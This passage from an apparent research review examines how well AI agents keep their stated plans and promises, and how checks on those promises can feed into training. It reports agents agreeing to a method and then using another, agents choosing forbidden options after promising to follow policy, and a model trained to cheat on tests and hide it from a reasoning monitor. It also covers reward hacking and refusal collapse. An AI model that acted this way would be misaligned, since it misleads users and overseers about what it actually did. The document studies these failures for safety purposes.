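Where simple rules couldn't match a claim to an action, a model judge decided whether the log supported the claim. The researchers checked 99 of these decisions by hand. The judge had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they considered unsupported and rejected 7 of the 36 they considered supported. Because the judge accepted so many unsupported claims, the researchers drew no conclusions from its overall figure of 35.3 percent unsupported claims. The divergence measure doesn't use this judge.

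They also asked whether an agent's report resembles its plan more than its work when the work departs from the plan. For each report, they took the share of the actions it listed that occurred in order in the plan and subtracted the share that occurred in order in the log. This score tended to be higher when the work diverged more from the plan (correlation 0.55), and they concluded that reports drift back towards abandoned plans.

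Part of that correlation is built into the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log. The score then can't be positive, whatever the agent writes. Repeating the calculation with reports from other sessions would show how much of the correlation is left.

### Agreeing to a method and using another

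A user may care about how an agent works as well as the result. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether agents follow instructions about method, such as reading 50 files one at a time, when they also have a tool that can process the files in a batch. The compliance gap is the rate at which agents agree to use the method minus the rate at which they actually use it, as recorded in the tool log.

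In the default condition, none of the six models read the files individually in any of 60 sessions, although they agreed to do so at least 90 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions, so its gap was 100 percentage points. Compliance was very different for other kinds of task:

| Instruction | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
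| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% | 0–100% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on to the next | 63% | 0–100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

Shin attributes this pattern to training. People who rate a model's answers see the text but not the tool calls, so training rewards written reasons and doesn't reward reading files one by one. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied what the training rewarded. In the closest test, a pilot, Shin trained two small models on examples of compliant runs. They chose the instructed tool more often but still never completed the whole task as instructed. The paper's theorem that the gap is inevitable doesn't confirm the explanation either. A reward that depends only on text favours neither honest agents nor those that take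 shortcuts, so to conclude that agents will break their promises, the proof has to assume that they will choose whatever takes less effort.

The zero percent result also depends heavily on how the request was worded. The paper quotes the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't name a method. If that was the whole request, an agent that used the batch tool didn't disobey it, though it still broke any promise it had made to read the files individually. When the user told the agents not to read in batches, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini always complied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small complied at least 90 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 complied 10 percent of the time, and GPT-4o never did. In another experiment, a single correction during the session made the agents comply in all 30 default runs.

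The paper has a single author, and the models it tested were already old when it appeared in May 2026. The paper is good evidence that an agent can agree to a method and then ignore it, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents.

### Can text alone reveal the gap?

Shin also claims to prove that no reader, human or machine, can detect the gap from an agent's text alone. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that analysing a message can't extract more information than the message contains. Let Y be the agent's text and B its behaviour, with B = 1 if it followed the method and B = 0 if it didn't. The proof separates behaviour into the part that the text predicts, E[B | Y], and a remainder:

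D = B − E[B | Y]

It then shows that no analysis of Y can reveal anything about D.

D measures only the uncertainty that remains after a reader's best possible guess, so it leaves out the part of behaviour that the reader can predict. Suppose agents that read files individually tend to mention details from each one. Then 80 percent of detailed reports might come from compliant runs, compared with only 10 percent of vague reports. Someone who saw only the reports could sort the runs fairly well.

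The proof also assumes that D is statistically independent of the text. In this example it isn't, because D is either 0.2 or −0.8 after a detailed report and either 0.9 or −0.1 after a vague one. When compliance is a yes-or-no matter, the assumption can hold only if the text always reveals whether the agent complied or never gives any information about it. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that the text is uninformative.

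The paper's own data don't settle the question either. Nine volunteers and six language models read the text from 29 sessions and sorted the sessions into genuine, partial and false compliance. The models were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, and 60 percent at best. Shin compares this with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three answers. If the models did beat chance, the text contained some information about behaviour, contrary to the theorem's assumption. But 15 of the 29 sessions were compliant, so a judge that answered "genuine" every time would have scored 52 percent. Compared with that score, most of the models showed no clear ability to tell the sessions apart.

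The volunteers' majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant sessions as compliant. Shin takes this as confirmation that the text is uninformative, but random guessing would produce a result this bad only about 0.2 percent of the time. It seems more likely that the volunteers were too suspicious or that something in the text misled them.

An agent can write "I read each file individually" whether or not it did, while the tool log records which files it opened and how. A careful reader may sometimes notice that a report is too vague to be true, but a monitor with the log can check the report against the recorded actions.

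### A promise that every agent makes

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked agents how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. Each agent then chose an option in a workplace scenario, received a message challenging its decision, and chose again. The researchers scored the second choice. The 96 test items covered 12 regulated fields, and in three quarters of the items the scenario added a specific pressure, such as urgency or a manager's demand.

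In every run, the agent promised to follow the rules. A model judge gave each promise at least 4 out of 5 for strength. These are the results when the agent had a written role that described it as unwilling to bend rules, along with notes about past occasions when it had resisted pressure:

| Model | Chose a forbidden option despite the promise |
|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.5% |
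| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.2% |

All the agents made the promise, so these figures are the rates at which they broke the rules. The promise could not be used to predict which agent would break them, or when. It was just as strong without the written role and notes, but Gemma then broke the rules in nearly 9 percent of runs. Removing the role and notes made no clear difference for the other two models.

The real rates could be somewhat higher. The judge couldn't determine the final choice in 80 of the 5,760 runs, and 60 of those involved GLM. If all 60 were violations, GLM's rate would be about 9 or 10 percent. The multiple-choice format probably has a larger effect. Choosing from a list is easier than following a policy through a long series of tool calls, and the agent made its promise only two messages earlier. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may hide variation that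 would appear in free-form actions.

### Plans that people give to agents

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans that agents received as instructions, so a departure is disobedience and not a broken promise. Their measures would work equally well for an agent's own plan. They analysed 21,120 runs by a coding agent, SWE-agent, with four models. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They calculated three scores for each run:

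- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occurred.
- Order is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences came in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were planned or occurred. It falls if the agent does something outside the plan.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. One agent reproduced the bug before navigating the code, then patched and validated. All four phases occurred, but at most three of them, such as reproduce, patch and validate, were in the right order. Its order score is therefore 0.75, and with full marks for coverage and fidelity, its overall score is 0.91. Another agent only navigated and patched, so it scored 0.5 for both coverage and order. With full marks for fidelity, it still gets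 0.63 overall, even though it did no testing.

When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still went through most of the same phases, usually in the same order. A match between plan and behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the plan guided the agent. When they told the agents to patch the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. An unusual plan is a better test of whether an agent follows its instructions, and the same should be true of plans that the agent announces itself.

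In four settings that removed or added a phase, average overall scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, depending on the model, the plan and whether the agent fixed the bug. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score because it often wrote tool calls in the wrong format until the software ended the run. Such a run scores badly for missing phases even though the agent never chose to skip them. Repeating the plan every five steps improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the other three models' compliance about the same, but it helped all four models fix more bugs.

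Following the standard plan wasn't always a sign of good work. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed it more closely on bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. GPT-5 mini tended to do the opposite, though the difference could be chance. It often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs, where the description already made the problem clear.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

The studies don't measure the same thing, as a side-by-side comparison shows.

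| Study | What the agent is held to | What counts against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | its own plan | any step missing or out of order | 32–88% of plans broken |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | steps gathered from a whole session | each step without a match | 36% of steps on average |
| Shin | a method the user wants | work done by another method | 3–100%, depending on the task |
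| Kang and colleagues | a general promise to follow policy | a forbidden final choice | 2.9–6.2% of runs |
| Liu and colleagues | a plan from the developer | missing, misplaced or extra phases | scores of 0.34–0.92 for altered plans |

The same behaviour can get very different results depending only on how strict the check is. Suppose that in each of 100 runs an agent plans to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, but skips only the reproduction step. If the check requires every step, all 100 runs fail. The average divergence is 0.25, because the agent carried out three quarters of the steps. On the scale that Liu and colleagues use, every run scores 0.83.

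The results also depend on how the program obtains the statement. Kang and colleagues asked for the promise directly, so they had no plan steps to extract. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to find plans in ordinary conversation, where mistakes are much more likely. In the poker study, a crude parser raised one model's apparent mismatch from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Actions can also be easy or hard to classify. When Liu and colleagues had two people sort 320 actions into the four broad phases, they and the program agreed almost perfectly. But the two people who judged whole plans for Oota and colleagues often disagreed.

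The remaining differences come partly from the tasks and the models. With the same kind of check, Gemma kept 61 percent of its plans on WebArena but 12 percent on SWE-bench, where DeepSeek kept about twice as many as Gemma. Task and wording mattered even more in Shin's experiments, where the same models completely ignored one instruction and followed another almost every time. The rates also depend on which situations researchers choose to test. Shin's file-reading test offered the agent a tempting shortcut, and most of the scenarios that Kang and colleagues used put the agent under pressure, so neither rate measures how often an agent fails to do what it said it would in ordinary work.

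Finally, an agent may have good reasons to change its plan. Suppose it writes, "I'll fix the parser", then finds that the parser is fine and announces that it will look at the code that loads the settings. The check used by Oota and colleagues would still look for the parser fix. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's method would add the new step to the plan without removing the old one. Both methods would count the abandoned step against the agent, even if the developer had read the announcement and agreed with it.

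## What happens when agents are trained or blocked on the results?

A developer can keep a check's verdict for later review, use it to block an action, or turn it into a reward or penalty during training. A check that works well for one of these purposes can do harm in another, because different errors are acceptable in each.

Monitor errors matter least when people review the results, because a reviewer can look at the trace and dismiss a false alarm. A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can also correct the overall count. The monitor from the earlier example catches 90 percent of broken promises and flags 10 percent of kept ones. If it raises 140 alarms on 1,000 promises, the agent probably broke about (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 percent, of them.

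Errors matter more when a check blocks actions, because a false alarm stops correct work and a missed violation may be irreversible. The designer also has to decide what happens when the check can't return a result. The rules in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reject any claim about a report's status that has no defined check, block the action if the checker is unavailable, and allow at most two revisions of a blocked action. That caution suits medical records, but it would stop a coding agent that had merely promised to write clean code. *RegHarness* (2026), which controls robots, accepts a step only if its verifier has passed it. One of its checks fails a grasp if the gripper's reading is below 0.03, though according to the paper this can reject a grasp that holds. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns developers' corrections into checks for coding agents, activates a check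 only if it returns the expected result on every validation case. A clear rule without such a check remains written guidance.

Training works fairly well despite random errors. If the agent gets one point whenever the monitor above reports a promise as kept, it averages 0.9 points for keeping a promise and 0.1 for breaking one, so it still learns to keep its promises. Systematic errors are much worse because they can reward the wrong behaviour every time. If the monitor misreads "touch" as "edit", the agent scores as well by deleting settings.yaml and writing a replacement as it does by keeping the config promise. A reviewer might see such a case occasionally, but during training the agent tries many variations and the ones that score well are reinforced, so it may learn to exploit the error routinely.

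### From a formula to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. With a temporal promise, the right reward for an action depends on what happened earlier. The standard solution, according to *Jaxolotl* (2026), is to translate the formula into an automaton and train the agent on the environment's state and the automaton's state together. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) similarly uses a finite-state machine to specify the reward.

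For the promise "I'll test my latest changes and then commit", the machine can reuse the three states of the fresh-test monitor and add a fourth, "kept". It starts in "needs a test" and stops at the first commit:

| Current state | Edit | Test | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs a test | no change, 0 | go to "may commit", 0 | go to "broken", −1 |
| may commit | go to "needs a test", 0 | no change, 0 | go to "kept", +1 |

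"Kept" is the accepting state. In the running example (edit, test, edit, commit), the second edit returns the machine to "needs a test", so the commit scores −1. If the agent had run another test before the commit, it would have scored +1. The files and the command could be identical in both cases, so the training software has to track the machine's state to tell them apart.

A reward that comes only at the end gives the agent little guidance at first. One remedy is to give a small bonus for entering "may commit" and take it back whenever the machine leaves that state. If the bonus were not taken back, the agent could collect it repeatedly by editing and testing in a loop. Toro Icarte and Klassen describe automated versions of such extra rewards. They also use the machine to work out what reward an action would have received in other states, so one commit can teach the agent about both rows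 of the table.

The choice of accepting states matters because an agent could earn a full reward for satisfying a stated intention vacuously. For example, a faithful automaton for "I'll run the tests before I commit" accepts a run in which the agent does nothing. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow project rules, avoids this problem by marking a rule "inapplicable" when the agent's work never brought it into scope. Training could give no reward for an "inapplicable" result. However, too narrow a test of scope hides violations, according to the paper.

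### Training on instructions and stated steps

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained language models on instructions that a short program can check, such as word limits and required keywords. The model wrote 16 answers to each request, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on a benchmark whose 25 types of instruction were also in the training data. On 58 new types, it improved from 25.5 to 44.6 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9 instead of 44.6, but its tables list that score for a different model.) An agent that learned to keep a few kinds of promise might likewise be much less reliable at keeping others.

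The training also made the model worse at answering the request itself. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One answer to a maths problem about a flower shop kept repeating the required keywords in bold. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second model's rating of the whole answer to the reward, which brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6. They recommend this combination as a good balance, but it scored only 30 on new types of instruction, losing most of what the training had gained there.

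Some self-driving research trains models on something closer to a statement of intent. In Zheng, Huang and colleagues' *DriveMA* (2026), a model first states a manoeuvre, such as "accelerate, go straight", and then generates the car's path for the next few seconds. A program works out which manoeuvre the path represents and rewards the model if it matches the stated one. Adding this reward to one for good driving raised agreement from 88.5 to 98.8 percent, while the driving score rose only slightly, from 8.009 to 8.052.

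The reward for agreement between the statement and the path adjusts only the part of the output that contains the path. The statement has its own reward, for matching what an expert driver did, so the model can't easily increase its reward by making the statement vaguer. When Zheng and colleagues applied the same rewards to the whole output, agreement was 95.95 percent. Coding agents have no expert run for most tasks, so their statements would be harder to reward separately.

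The designers settled for fairly vague statements. They used a single label for speed over five seconds, with four possible values. Labelling each second separately produced 221 different patterns in the training data. These detailed labels improved the path when they were correct, but the model predicted them too poorly to benefit. The check is even coarser than the statements, because it treats a left turn and a change to the left lane as the same. A car therefore passes if it announces one and does the other.

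Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained models to split a question into smaller ones before searching for answers. Their reward measures the word overlap between each planned question and the model's reasoning at that step. Without this reward, accuracy on questions that need several searches was 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points lower. But when the reward kept rising with the overlap, training collapsed after about 90 steps because the model was copying its plan into its reasoning word for word. Qian and colleagues fixed this by giving the full reward for any overlap above 0.25.

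That reward compares two texts by the same model, so the model can easily earn it by copying. *PilotRL* (2025) instead uses a model judge to give each action 0, 1 or 2 points for following the current step of a plan, although another model writes the plan.

Researchers disagree about when to reward consistency. Qian and colleagues reward it only if the final answer has no overlap with the correct one, so that the consistency reward can't distract a model that is already succeeding. *MetaRAG* (2026) instead rewards agreement between a search agent's beliefs and its actions only if the answer is correct, because otherwise an agent could be rewarded for consistently acting on a false belief. Simply adding a consistency reward to a correctness reward may fail. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that equal rewards for correct answers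 and faithful reasoning often left a model worse on both than before training.

Agreement between an agent's stated reasoning and its actions can also improve without the reasoning guiding the actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare a driving model's reasoning in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a reward that also checks whether its reasoning fits the scene and is consistent from step to step. This model responded 1.6 times as well as an existing one when they altered the scene, such as by adding or removing an obstacle. But they point out that a fully consistent explanation may still be a rationalisation of a decision the model reached some other way.

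### The incentive to say little

All these rewards depend on what the model chooses to say. If training pays an agent only for keeping its word, the safest policy is to promise nothing that it might fail to do. One way to measure how much a statement commits the agent to is to ask how many likely traces it rules out. If a share q of the likely traces would satisfy the statement,

informativeness = log₂(1 / q)

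In this example, the agent has 100 equally likely ways to fix a bug. It edits only parser.py in 25 of them and a config file in 4. "I'll edit only parser.py" rules out the other 75, so it has log₂(100/25) = 2 bits of information. "I'll make suitable changes" rules out none and has 0 bits. The table adds invented probabilities that the agent keeps each promise after making it, and compares three ways of rewarding the result.

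| Statement | Traces ruled out | Bits | Chance of keeping it | Average pay: 1 if kept | Bits if kept | Bits if kept, −5 if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll make suitable changes" | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "I won't touch the config files" | 4 | 0.06 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "I'll edit only parser.py" | 75 | 2.00 | 80% | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| "I'll change only line 214 of parser.py" | 99 | 6.64 | 30% | 0.30 | 1.99 | −1.51 |

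If each kept promise earns one point, the empty statement scores as well as any other and better than the useful one about parser.py. The config promise also earns the full point, though the agent would probably have kept it anyway. If the reward is instead proportional to the bits of information in the promise, the agent scores highest with a promise that it breaks 70 percent of the time. A penalty for broken promises can correct this. In this example, the parser.py promise scores highest if the penalty is between about 0.8 and 8. With a higher penalty, the agent scores better by promising almost nothing.

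The closest experiments concern factual accuracy, where a model can avoid errors by claiming less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried several rewards on the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Share of claims supported by evidence | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
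| accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The accuracy reward didn't make answers less detailed, even though Chen and colleagues had warned that it might. This may be because the formula divides the number of supported claims by the total plus one, so a single true claim earns 0.5 and nine earn 0.9. The model instead raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail made this worse. In an early experiment, a model asked to describe the lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then many correct facts about immigration law.

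*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) repeated this method with a tenth of the training steps. Accuracy rose slightly, but the number of supported claims fell. The paper also tested KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so a model should decline unless p is above two thirds. Several of the paper's training runs collapsed into refusals. The released KnowRL model declined most questions on one benchmark, and its score rose because refusals were left out. A count of kept promises has the same flaw if it leaves out everything the agent declined to promise.

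### Remedies and their drawbacks

A developer can require each announcement to contain certain items, such as the files the agent will edit and the tests it will run. But the agent can still write "files: anything in the project" or pad the announcement with trivial promises. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes this weakness in rewards that count how many items on a list an answer covers, since an answer can score well despite containing much poor material. It proposes also scoring the share of the content that is necessary and correct. For promises, someone would have to judge which ones are necessary. Strict requirements may also force the agent to name files before it has read enough code to know which ones it will edit.

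Rewarding informative statements has problems beyond overpromising. A statement's informativeness depends on which traces count as likely, so an agent that edits the config carelessly in most runs would get more reward for promising not to. Informativeness also differs from importance. If an agent would delete the production database in one run out of 10,000, a promise never to do so provides only about 0.00014 bits of information, whereas a pointless promise to edit files in alphabetical order might provide several bits.

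*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a related reward for a model's written reasoning. It compares the probability of the model's output after its own reasoning with the average probability of that output across all the reasoning sampled for the same prompt. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reasoning makes the output four times as likely, and the reward is high. But a model could get a high reward by giving ordinary words new meanings as a private code. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model if the same reasoning starts leading to different outputs. A reward of this kind couldn't replace the check on promises, because an agent that always did the opposite of what it announced would be just as predictable as an honest one.

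The most cautious remedy is to keep the checks out of training and use them only for review. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing. Penalising agents for their promises might make those less revealing too, though the experiments studied reasoning, which, unlike a promise, isn't addressed to anyone.

Later work suggests that some of this damage is reversible. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to pass visible programming tests by cheating and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. After they trained the model further with their reward and its penalty, the monitor caught 37.4 percent and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of the other runs. This training also made the model solve more tasks honestly. Without the penalty, the monitor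 caught 54.5 percent of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1 percent of the other runs.

Keeping the checks out of training doesn't fully protect them either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning can also become less revealing when rewards fail to capture what the developer wants. It lists other suspected causes, including the grader accidentally seeing the reasoning and one model writing both the reasoning and the graded answer. An agent's announcements could change for similar reasons even if no reward depends on them. Keeping the checks out of training also means giving up a training signal that removed most of the mismatches in the driving experiment.

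As a compromise, developers can train on some checks and reserve others for evaluation, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with their 58 new types of instruction. They can then use the reserved checks to test whether the agent has learned to keep promises in general or only to satisfy the checks it trained on. The reserved checks gradually become less useful for this if developers keep choosing the version of the agent that scores best on them, because that choice is itself a form of training.
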